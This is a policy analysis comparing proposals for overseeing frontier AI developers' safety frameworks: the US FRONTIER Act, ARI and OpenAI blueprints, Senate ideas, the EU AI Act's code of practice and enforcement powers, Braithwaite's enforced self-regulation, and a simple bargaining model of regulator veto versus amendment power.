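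Developers reasonably worry about a slow or understaffed agency, and the deadline rule protects them from one. But the less money Congress gives CAISI, the more models reach the public without an evaluation. A developer that did not want an evaluation finished might also be slow to answer CAISI's questions, unless the law paused the deadline while CAISI waited.

ARI notes that Anthropic and Google have also published blueprints for federal legislation. All three companies have an interest in rules they find acceptable, but that alone doesn't make their proposals wrong.

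### Proposals in the Senate

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI developers, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harm. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the proposal would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were meeting the duty, and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks.

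A duty of care would let the government judge a company's precautions without first writing a detailed standard. A reasonableness standard can also adapt to new technology better than a list of tests can. But Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable, and a developer would have the same difficulty and might learn the standard only when the secretary rejected its evidence. The negotiators were also debating a role for the federal courts if the government wanted to block a release, where companies could challenge the decision.

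Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was more specific about who should write the standards. At a hearing in July, she argued against letting companies certify themselves, according to EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. On 7 October she released a six-part outline, summarised in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would verify that developers met federal safeguards before releasing a model.

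An audit before release could give the auditor a veto, depending on whether a developer may release a model that fails. It also matters whether NIST's standards would be binding. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* praised Cantwell's choice of NIST because its standards are usually voluntary and companies help to develop them. If Congress made compliance with them a condition of release, they would be much closer to the mandatory rules that Cato opposes.

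Some lawmakers would write safety rules directly into law. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their advanced systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to permanently ban superintelligent AI. Congress can write rules like these without knowing much about a company's tests, but few details in a safety framework are that simple.

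### The case for competing private verifiers

Supporters of private verification think a central regulator would write rules that soon went out of date. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He wants the government to set one public standard and license competing organisations to find the best ways to measure whether companies meet it. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice.

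Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed an earlier and more voluntary version of this scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would authorise and oversee private certifiers, and developers could choose whether to seek certification. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and gives legal protection to the verifiers instead.

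Competition among verifiers has an advantage when nobody knows the best test. If a single regulator chose a poor test for cyberattack capability, every developer would use it, whereas if five verifiers chose five tests, one might catch something the others missed, and the rest could copy it. A private body can also change its methods without the months of public notice and comment that a federal rule normally needs, although the FRONTIER Act would hold it to the plan that the Under Secretary approved.

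However, verifiers would compete for developers' business as well as on accuracy, and a developer may prefer the least demanding one. The threat of losing a licence should discourage leniency, but the government may discover a lenient verifier only after something has gone wrong, and catastrophes are too rare to give verifiers much of a track record.

Under the FRONTIER Act, applicants to become verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. ARI would go further by passing developers' fees through a fund that the regulator runs, capping the share of a verifier's income that can come from any one company, rotating verifiers, and restricting movement of staff between verifiers and developers.

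ARI's clearest disagreement with the FRONTIER Act is over legal liability. The bill protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since one mistake could lead to claims far larger than their fees. ARI accepts limited protection while government examiners do the same work alongside the verifiers, but not once the public depends on the verifiers. It fears a large market of verifiers who are not liable for their own negligence.

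The licensing rule also gives an IVO a reason to recommend many corrections, because it can defend its licence by showing that it recommended the right one. The IVO loses little by adding recommendations, and the developer doesn't have to adopt them. A report with 80 recommendations may protect the IVO well but leave the developer unsure which few matter. If Congress made corrections binding, a developer would have more reason to contest the weak ones, but Congress would have to deal with the constitutional limits on private bodies making rules.

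### Whether the government has the staff

All of these plans would need a capable government office, even those that rely mostly on private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, rules for licensing IVOs, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant, all within 180 days of the Act becoming law. A new office would have to do this work while it was still hiring staff.

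Congress might also create these duties without funding them. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, released in June, would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The FRONTIER Act has no such section. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the June draft's authors split it into 11 bills for different committees, so funding for CAISI could pass or fail separately from the FRONTIER Act.

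ARI's plan would need the most examiners. The government would continuously examine every covered developer in five areas of risk, with a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. ARI proposes dedicated funding and the special pay and hiring powers of a national laboratory. It expects the government to run short of capacity before competence, and would use private verifiers to handle the volume. OpenAI also wants faster hiring, better pay and access to classified computing for CAISI, but would delay compulsory evaluations until CAISI was ready.

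The government already has some of the necessary knowledge. At the July hearing, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University pointed out that it employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts, including at the national laboratories. These experts may know more than an AI company about what would help somebody build a weapon, but they are less likely to know how to monitor thousands of AI agents during a training run, or how long a new method of supervision will keep working.

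The staffing problem is therefore worse for some powers than for others. A small team of weapons specialists could help write a limit on dangerous assistance that applied to every developer. Judging whether each company's tests and controls meet that limit takes more people, with regular access to the companies. Drafting each company's framework would take still more, because officials would need to understand how the company is organised well enough to assign the work. None of the proposals calls for a federal office to draft companies' frameworks or shows that one could do so today.

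Private verifiers could not easily replace government examiners. ARI believes no healthy market for them exists. The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage by giving the largest developers a year to hire an IVO, counted from when the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If nobody qualifies for a licence, the duty to obtain an adequacy review never begins. ARI's approach avoids that outcome by having the government examine developers from the start, but it depends on the government finding examiners.

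### Political misuse

An official who can stop a release can also favour a friendly company or punish a critic. The risk is greatest when the official doesn't have to give reasons. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria, and proposes clear rules to fix this.

The FRONTIER Act has several protections against this. The Secretary must put the grounds for a final order in writing, publish the order (with redactions), and notify Congress within three days. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill also makes its procedure the only way a federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would end any informal blocking on those grounds.

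But the Secretary is a political appointee and doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. Apart from constitutional claims, a developer can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaces it, which could take 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing before then, but the Secretary holds it. In a fast-moving industry, that delay could let a rival take the lead. ARI's version of the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

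OpenAI's plan avoids this abuse by giving officials no power to block, but that also leaves them unable to act when a developer ignores a serious warning. A written standard would leave less room for favouritism under either approach, because a company could show that it had met the requirement and ask why the government had stopped it anyway.

### After the November elections

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December, Saxena reported. The midterm elections then gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If H.R. 9925 doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

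The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over frontier-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version, which would preserve state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Politico reported that she may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models. By 29 November Trahan had not released the full text, so it was unclear whether a developer would have to adopt an IVO's correction.

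Senate negotiators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. With the Democratic majority, Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee in January, which would give her outline more weight than it had in October.

In September, President Donald Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, and Democrats alone are well short of that. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for legislation where the parties agree but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

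The table sets the main proposals against the five degrees of power. The FRONTIER Act entries describe the July text.

| Proposal | Publication | Approve or reject | Reasons and recommendations | Amend | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers publish frameworks | No approval of frameworks; Secretary can stop a model in an emergency | IVO recommends corrections; no clear duty to adopt them | No | Government writes minimum requirements; developers write frameworks |
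| ARI blueprint | Developers file frameworks and the regulator publishes them | Government judges adequacy and can penalise; a dispute may halt work | Examiners' findings feed into the next standards | No, but an emergency order can impose safeguards | Government writes binding standards; developers write frameworks |
| OpenAI blueprint | Developers publish frameworks | No | CAISI recommends safeguards; developer decides and publishes its response | No | Developers write frameworks; CAISI writes standards for assessors |
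| Senate negotiations, September | Not settled | Government might block a model, with a role for the courts | Not settled | Not proposed | Congress writes a general duty of reasonable care |
| Cantwell outline | Developers disclose material risks | Audit before release; effect of failing not settled | Not settled | Not proposed | NIST writes standards |

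## The European Union's code of practice and its review of developers' frameworks

The European Union already has the kind of office that the American proposals would create. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, began enforcing rules for the most advanced AI models on 2 August 2026. A general code of practice lists what a developer's framework must contain, and each company that signs the code writes its own framework and sends it to the AI Office. The Commission could have rejected the code and written rules to replace it, but nobody has to approve the individual frameworks.

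The underlying duties come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, and the Act has no revenue test.

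The article that imposes these duties is short and never mentions a safety framework. The requirement to write one comes from the code.

### Who wrote the code

The AI Office appointed independent chairs to run four working groups on the code, rather than writing it itself or leaving the job to industry. Australia leaves the drafting of its online safety codes to industry, but the regulator writes the rules if it rejects industry's draft. ActuIA's *AI Act* reports that 13 independent experts developed the EU code, with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics and rights holders. Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

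The European Commission (2025) published the result as three separately authored chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for every developer of general-purpose models, and the third is for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

The experts published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text was due in May, but they published it on 10 July 2025. That was three weeks before the legal duties took effect, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

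### Outside testing, from the first draft to the last

The code's rule on external testing changed considerably during drafting. The first draft asked developers for sufficient testing by independent experts before release, without specifying how much was sufficient. Technology trade groups objected that EU legislators had considered compulsory external assessment and left it out of the Act. Civil society groups argued that a company in a hurry to release a model shouldn't be the only judge of the model's safety.

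The third draft was firmer. It required developers to obtain an independent assessment of a model's systemic risks before putting the model on the market, unless they could show that it was similarly safe to an earlier one.

The July text still requires outside evaluators, but now only to test what the model can do. The developer decides what the results mean for the overall risk. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the full process. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, and explain to the AI Office why the exception applied.

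The trade groups failed to remove the requirement for outside testing, but they got some of the narrower terms they wanted. It is hard to say how much of the narrowing was due to lobbying, since qualified testers are scarce and a rule that nobody could obey would not have helped anyone. The final rule is more precise than the first draft and goes further than the laws of California, New York and Illinois, none of which requires outsiders to test a model.

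Civil society groups had less success on discrimination. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the third moved it to a list of risks that developers might consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final text names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have some freedom to decide which of them are systemic. The AI Office might not accept a decision to leave out fundamental rights, since the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to them alongside the four named risks.

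Public drafting gave critics a text to argue over, and *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) reports that the code was still the subject of "heated discussions" in August 2025. But the chairs decided what to do with the comments. A developer that disliked a sentence could complain or decline to sign, so it could not treat the code as its own work, as it might a framework it had written itself.

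### The Commission's power over the code

Article 56 of the Act gave the Commission a strong formal power. It could write "common rules" for developers if nobody had finished a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office judged the code inadequate. A committee of member-state representatives would have had to vote on the rules. They would have been a backstop for the general code, not for any one company's framework. The article does not provide for the Commission to rewrite a clause of the code and put the changed version into force, so it had to influence the wording earlier, while the AI Office was running the process.

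By July, the timetable had made it awkward to reject the code. If the Commission had refused it, developers would have had legal duties from 2 August and no agreed way to meet them, while officials started drafting common rules. On 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate. Approval the day before the deadline is weak evidence that the code was good, though the two bodies might well have reached the same verdict with six more months, since officials had followed the drafting from the start.

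The Act originally also let the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity" within the Union, in the words of a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 removed this power. The European Union reasoned that the codes do not need formal approval because they have limited legal effect and give no "presumption of conformity". Under such a presumption, a developer that followed the code would be treated as complying with the Act unless someone proved otherwise. Without one, a developer can use the code to help demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that it broke the law.

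The Commission must now assess whether the code covers the Act's obligations, publish its assessment, and keep monitoring whether the code achieves its objectives. The loss of formal approval probably changes little for developers, who were already using the code on the basis of the adequacy finding.

The Commission's power to write common rules appears to have survived the amendment. Read literally, the deadline of August 2025 applies only to an unfinished code, so the Commission might still be able to use the power if it later found the existing code inadequate. A developer might argue that the power was only meant for the first round. This could matter because a code that experts settled in July 2025 may not suit the models of 2027. The AI Office can convene a revision, but the companies would have to agree to sign it.

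### Who signed and who refused

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission had promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, so signing doesn't prove that a company believes in the code. Some may have signed because it seemed the easiest way to comply.

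Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

Kaplan had a point about the text, because some of what the code contains, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, isn't in the Act. But the Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and somebody has to work out what that involves. A code that only repeated the Act wouldn't help developers follow it.

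Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the Act. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither a code nor a recognised European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a developer compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps, and warns that the developer may receive more requests for information. The voluntary code therefore works something like a minimum standard even for a company that rejects it.

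It also means, oddly, that the AI Office may say nothing about the framework a signatory sends it, even though the Act expressly provides for the Commission to assess whether a non-signatory's approach is adequate.

### What a signatory has to write

The safety and security chapter requires much of what OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already contained, but it sets stricter standards than the American state laws for how developers explain their choices. A signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached, so that the framework still applies when the model improves. For each tier, the developer describes the safeguards that would be needed and estimates when it will have a model that reaches that tier. The framework must also say who inside the company is responsible for each risk, and whether governments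 or other outsiders have any influence over decisions to go ahead.

The developer then has to justify its tiers and explain how they keep the risk acceptable. It promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

As in California, the developer decides what "acceptable" means, but in the EU it must give a regulator its reasons. OpenAI's rivals clause would be hard to defend purely as a business decision. The AI Office could ask why a risk to Europeans becomes more acceptable because another company has created a similar one. OpenAI could answer that its own safeguards would then achieve little, because criminals would use the rival's model. The AI Office might not be convinced, but it could not remove the clause.

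A developer must finish its first framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, and of each update, within five business days of finishing it. At least once a year, it must also review whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer has complied with it, and give the AI Office the results.

The second document is a model report, which applies the framework to one model. It describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and the reasons for concluding that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also includes any reports from outside testers. Developers normally have to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

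A developer must send the AI Office its model report by the time the model goes on the market. If it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report first, it may send the full version up to 15 business days later, so the AI Office could receive the complete case for a model's safety three weeks after the public starts using it. This timing suits an industry that releases models every few months, but it means the report can't serve as an application for permission.

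The AI Act includes a procedure for approving some AI systems before they are sold, but the EU chose not to apply it to frontier models. Under the amended Act, the AI Office will be responsible for testing certain high-risk systems, using outside assessment bodies, to verify that they may be sold. This covers systems that already need a third-party check and either come from the same company as the underlying model or form part of a very large online platform.

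### From a question to a recall

The developer with the multiple-choice quiz on biological weapons would have more trouble under the EU's code than under California's law, because the code calls for evaluations at least as good as the state of the art, and a short quiz is well below that. If the developer had signed the code, the AI Office could tell it that its framework fell short.

The AI Office would probably start by talking with the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Office's first tool of choice and says formal powers are for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

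If the developer refused to change its position, the Commission could use *Article 91* (European Commission online text) to request the documents that the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The developer must supply this material and can be fined if it is incomplete or misleading.

The AI Office could then test the model itself. *Article 92* allows an evaluation if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office must consult the AI Board first. It can bring in independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. For example, a team of biologists could spend two weeks trying to get dangerous help from the model, as the developer should have done.

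Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's text, the Commission may request safeguards once an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

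If the biologists find nothing alarming, the Commission's position is weaker, even though the developer's framework still contains a poor test and its next model may be more dangerous. Article 93 lets the Commission request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but oddly does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. Without a worrying evaluation, the Commission apparently can't use Article 93 to request a better test under Article 55. It could fine the developer for breaching Article 55, but would have to prove that the quiz fell short of the Act's own broad wording and not just of the code. It could also restrict or withdraw the model where "necessary and appropriate", although a court might find that excessive for a model that had just passed a hard test.

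The omission may be a drafting error. Either way, the Commission has firmer powers over the model than over the framework. It can require a safeguard for a dangerous model, much as an American emergency order could under the FRONTIER Act, and it does not have to show that a catastrophe is imminent. None of the three articles lets it write the safeguard into the company's framework.

### Promises that the Commission can make binding

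A developer's own words can become legally binding on it in one way. During a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, the developer may offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the commitments binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare likens this to EU competition law, where companies under investigation can offer commitments to settle a case.

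This comes close to enforced self-regulation, since the company writes the commitment and the regulator accepts or declines it. The developer with the quiz might offer two weeks of specialist testing for every new model. It would know its staff and release schedule well enough to offer something it could carry out, and the Commission would get a precise promise that the company couldn't drop in its next revision. When Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, no official could hold the company to it.

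But the Commission can threaten a fine or recall during negotiations, so it could end up dictating the wording, and the developer may then put no more effort into the commitment than the decision requires. Binding commitments can also become outdated. A test that was good in 2026 could be a waste of time two years later, and the developer would need the Commission's agreement to stop running it.

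### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not use these powers until a year after developers' duties began on 2 August 2025. During that year, the AI Office received information from companies and held compliance dialogues with them. The Commission wrote that these dialogues would continue, and perhaps intensify, once enforcement began. It also said that most of the relevant developers had signed the code and were implementing it.

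Dialogue at this stage helps officials learn how the companies work and lets engineers admit that a test is failing without risking an immediate fine. A company can also fix a weakness in days, whereas a formal case might take many months.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't tell what the dialogues achieve. The Commission says they are meant to improve how developers assess and reduce systemic risks, but outsiders could check this only if it showed them frameworks from before and after a dialogue. The Act imposes confidentiality on what developers hand over, and the code asks them to publish summaries only where these are needed to deal with systemic risks. The public may therefore not learn whether the AI Office suggested an improvement to a framework, or whether it noticed a weakness that remains.

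The AI Office has some help in finding out what happens inside companies. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts has begun to meet and can alert the office to a systemic risk. The office also has a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. For example, if a signatory's framework promises specialist testing that never takes place, an employee who knows this can now tell the office.

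Staffing could limit all of this. The 2026 amendment requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget process, but it also makes the office solely responsible for many AI systems as well as models. Evaluating one frontier model might occupy the office's best specialists for weeks. If it can manage only a few evaluations a year, it will have to rely on documents that developers wrote and on discussions about them.

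Responsibility for a framework's content is nevertheless easier to assign in Europe than it would be under a system of approval. A developer whose model did serious harm could not claim that the AI Office had approved its framework or that following the code settled the matter. It might point out that officials had read the framework months earlier and raised no objection. That would embarrass the AI Office, but because the office has no duty to respond, its silence would be a much weaker defence than its approval.

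## How the power to redraft changes what developers write

The binding commitments that a developer can offer the European Commission resemble a system that John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed for big companies in general. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), he wanted the law to make each company write its own rules, submit them for approval, and face prosecution for breaking them. He drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at 50 transnational companies. Ayres and Braithwaite published a revised and expanded version of the paper in a 1992 book.

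Braithwaite's agency can approve rules or return them, but not redraft them. A company that knows this may write different rules than it would for a reviewer who can change the text. Economists have used simple models to work out some of the differences, and the results depend heavily on how much the reviewer knows.

### Rules that a company writes and the state enforces

Under Braithwaite's scheme, the government orders every large company to write rules for the hazards of its own business. Citizens' groups and other outsiders comment on the draft. A government agency then approves the rules, or sends them back for revision if they are too lax. It cannot approve rules that fall below the legislature's minimum standards. After approval, breaking the rules is an offence.

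The company also enforces most of the rules itself. It sets up a compliance group, and government inspectors mainly check that the group is independent and tough. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime.

The developer with the multiple-choice quiz on biological weapons would need the agency to approve the quiz. The agency could not itself write a better test into the framework, but it could keep returning the framework until the developer proposed a serious one, perhaps two weeks of work by specialists. If a manager later cut the two weeks to two days to meet a release date, and wouldn't back down, the head of compliance would have to report it.

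Braithwaite thought that rules for a single company could be both simpler and more precise than rules for everyone. Most countries required company accounts to be "true and fair" or to follow accepted standards. These requirements were so vague that an accused company could easily find an eminent accountant to defend it. Legislatures could have written more precise rules, but no single set of detailed rules suits both a family shop and a multinational bank. A company that writes its own accounting rules only has to make them fit its own business.

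This kind of veto would help with the vagueness that the American state laws encourage. Braithwaite's agency could send back a phrase such as "monitoring appropriate to the level of risk" and ask for a number. The developer would still face a penalty for missing that number, so it would probably choose one it was certain to meet. If its system usually raises an alert within 30 minutes, the developer might promise six hours.

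A federal appeals court upheld civil penalties against the carmaker Chrysler for departing from specifications in its approved emissions certificate, although Chrysler argued that its cars still met the federal limits. Braithwaite welcomed the principle that approved rules bind a company, since they would mean little if the company could ignore them whenever it met the general standard. But a cautious lawyer would conclude that a company should include in an approved document only what the agency insists on.

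Braithwaite also expected company rules to change faster than government ones. When scientists discover a new industrial carcinogen, an agency may need years to write a general rule, because every affected industry will object to a different part of it. Under his scheme, every company would have to write stricter rules at once, and willing companies could follow their own while the agency was still arguing with the rest. A company that invented a better test could also drop its old one without the agency worrying that every other company would demand the same exemption.

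He argued for internal inspectors partly because they inspected more than the government did. In 1968 an association of American securities dealers inspected 45% of its members. The following year the government inspected 5.5% of the dealers who didn't belong to it. At the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and employees knew when to expect the visit.

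### The weaknesses Braithwaite conceded

Company lawyers would surely slip provisions past the agency, because they would study their own rules more closely than any official could. Braithwaite admitted he had no satisfactory answer. He replied only that companies evade every kind of regulation, and do so more easily when the rules are complicated.

He also worried about cosy deals. National campaigners will fight a lax pollution standard for the whole country, but they rarely turn up to oppose a permit for one factory. Sometimes local people who fish in the river or work in the mine take their place. A safety framework has no such local group to scrutinise it, because the people a model might help someone poison could live anywhere, and few of them will read a draft of the developer's testing policy. Braithwaite proposed making some limits national and non-negotiable, such as the maximum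 amount of coal dust in a mine.

Managers could undermine the compliance group too, even if they couldn't openly overrule it. Braithwaite suggested giving the group control of its own budget and promotions, but he accepted that management could still refuse its travel requests or move it to worse offices. He had seen strong groups in the drug industry win arguments against executives who put profit ahead of safety, so he didn't think the problem was fatal.

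Approving a separate set of rules for every company takes staff. American mine-safety officials told Braithwaite that most plans took one person a couple of days to review, though an unusual one could take 30. They had sped up reviews partly by giving mines a questionnaire. About 90% of the dust-control plans that mines submitted were completed copies of this form, so the agency had decided what the plans would cover, even though the companies had technically written them.

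An AI regulator would oversee only a handful of developers, so it could manage without a standard form. It would also have few routine cases, since most new models come with some new method of testing or supervision.

Braithwaite saw an advantage in setting different rules for different companies, though this could be unfair. As a regulator tightens a general standard, compliance becomes more expensive and more companies decide to risk the penalty, so past some point a stricter standard makes overall performance worse. That point differs between companies, so an agency could demand more from those that can comply cheaply. In AI, the agency would have to expect complaints, because OpenAI, which put the rivals clause in its own framework, would be unlikely to ignore the government approving an easier framework for a competitor.

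No set of rules can cover every case, even one a company writes for itself. Braithwaite described an Australian company that was starting to keep "corporate case law". Staff would write down a hard decision and pass it up to someone who knew how the company had settled similar cases, who would answer in writing. OpenAI and the Midas Project might have had less to argue about over GPT-5.3-Codex if OpenAI had already published a ruling of this sort on its ambiguous sentence.

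### Bargaining over how strict a framework is

Braithwaite expected some companies to submit weak rules and negotiate. How much they would have to concede depends on what happens if their rules are rejected, as Romer and Rosenthal (1978) showed for local spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, an official such as a school superintendent wants as much money as possible and proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If rejection would leave the schools with nothing, voters who prefer a modest budget will approve a large one.

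The worse the default is for the voters, the more the superintendent can get. Most voters may therefore be better off if the superintendent can raise some tax without asking them, because they can then reject a proposal without closing the schools. Romer and Rosenthal saw a possible test in Oregon, where a school district could raise a certain amount without a vote. The amount depended on what the district had spent in 1916, increased by 6% a year, so it varied widely between districts and had nothing to do with what their schools currently spent.

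The same reasoning works for a safety framework. We can rate strictness from 0 (no safeguards) to 10 (the developer can't release the model at all). The developer wants 2, roughly the quiz, and the reviewer wants 8, roughly two weeks of specialist testing. Each prefers an outcome closer to its own number, and each knows what the other wants. The developer makes one offer. Under veto-only review, the reviewer either accepts it or gets the default. We assume that it accepts if the two are equally good.

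| What happens after a rejection | Default on the scale | Offers the reviewer would accept | What the developer offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No framework applies | 0 | Anything | 2 |
| Last year's framework stays in force | 5 | 5 or stricter | 5 |
| The government's own framework applies | 8 | Only 8 | 8 |
| The developer can't release the model | 10 | 6 or stricter | 6 |

If rejection would leave no framework in place, the reviewer has to choose between the quiz, at 2, and nothing, at 0. It approves the quiz because 2 is closer to the 8 it wants. If last year's framework would instead stay in force at 5, the reviewer would reject anything weaker, and the developer has no reason to offer anything stronger.

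Threatening a ban gets the reviewer a weaker framework than threatening to impose a government framework at 8. The ban is 2 points stricter than the reviewer wants, so the reviewer will accept anything up to 2 points too lax to avoid it. Once the penalty for rejection is stricter than the reviewer's ideal, making it even stricter weakens the framework that gets approved.

With the power to amend, the reviewer gets 8 in every row because it can change whatever the developer submits, so the default no longer matters. On these assumptions, anyone who shares the reviewer's aims would prefer this power to a veto.

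A reviewer with a veto usually does better in real bargaining than in Romer and Rosenthal's model. They assumed that the person making the offer knows exactly what the voters will accept. A developer that isn't sure whether the reviewer's minimum is 6 or 7 may offer 7, particularly if a rejection would delay a release. It could also submit several versions and let the reviewer pick, which would give the reviewer something close to a power to amend. Romer and Rosenthal also left out repeated votes. A reviewer who meets the same developer every year may reject one tolerable framework so that the developer will take next year's warning seriously.

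### Threats that a reviewer would not carry out

A threat to reject works only if the developer believes it. In the table, the reviewer thinks a ban is only as bad as a framework that is 2 points too lax, but a ban that hurt the developer's customers could seem much worse. If the reviewer thinks a ban is as bad as a framework that is 4 points too lax, it will accept a 4. If it thinks a ban is as bad as one that is 6 points too lax, it will accept a 2, which is exactly what the developer wanted, even though the law seems to give the government enormous power.

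The ban would hurt the developer as well, and probably much more. But that doesn't help the reviewer if the developer is confident the ban won't happen. A developer can make a ban harder to impose by signing up important customers before the review.

Legislators can make rejection more believable by choosing a default that the reviewer could live with. They might let existing customers keep the current model while forbidding the developer to release a new one. (Defaults vary a good deal in other industries. Rejecting an American fishery plan can leave the old catch rules in force, while a large bank that keeps submitting inadequate wind-down plans can face limits on its business.)

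Backstop drafting would bring the default close to what the reviewer wants, but only if the government is able to write a framework. If officials would need a year and staff they don't have, the developer will know. Suppose the trouble of drafting is as bad for the reviewer as a framework that is 2 points too lax. The developer can then offer 6, as it could under the threat of a ban. A government that wants to use this threat should probably have its own draft ready before it receives the developer's, even if it hopes never to use that draft.

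### What only the developer knows

The reviewer in the first example knows that it wants 8, but a reviewer of AI frameworks will often be less sure. In a separate example, the reviewer's best guess is that a new model needs safeguards at level 5, but every level between 2 and 8 is equally likely to be right. Only the developer has run the tests that show which level is right. Mistakes are scored by the square of their size, so missing by 2 points is four times as bad as missing by 1.

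If the government drafts the framework without knowing what the developer knows, it will choose a safeguard level of 5. Sometimes this will be exactly right and sometimes 3 points off, and the average squared error is 3. If the government leaves the choice to a developer that always wants safeguards 1 point too lax, the squared error is 1. If the developer wants them 3 points too lax, the squared error is 9. The government should let the developer decide if the developer's bias is less than about 1.7 points, the square root of 3, and draft the framework itself if the bias is greater.

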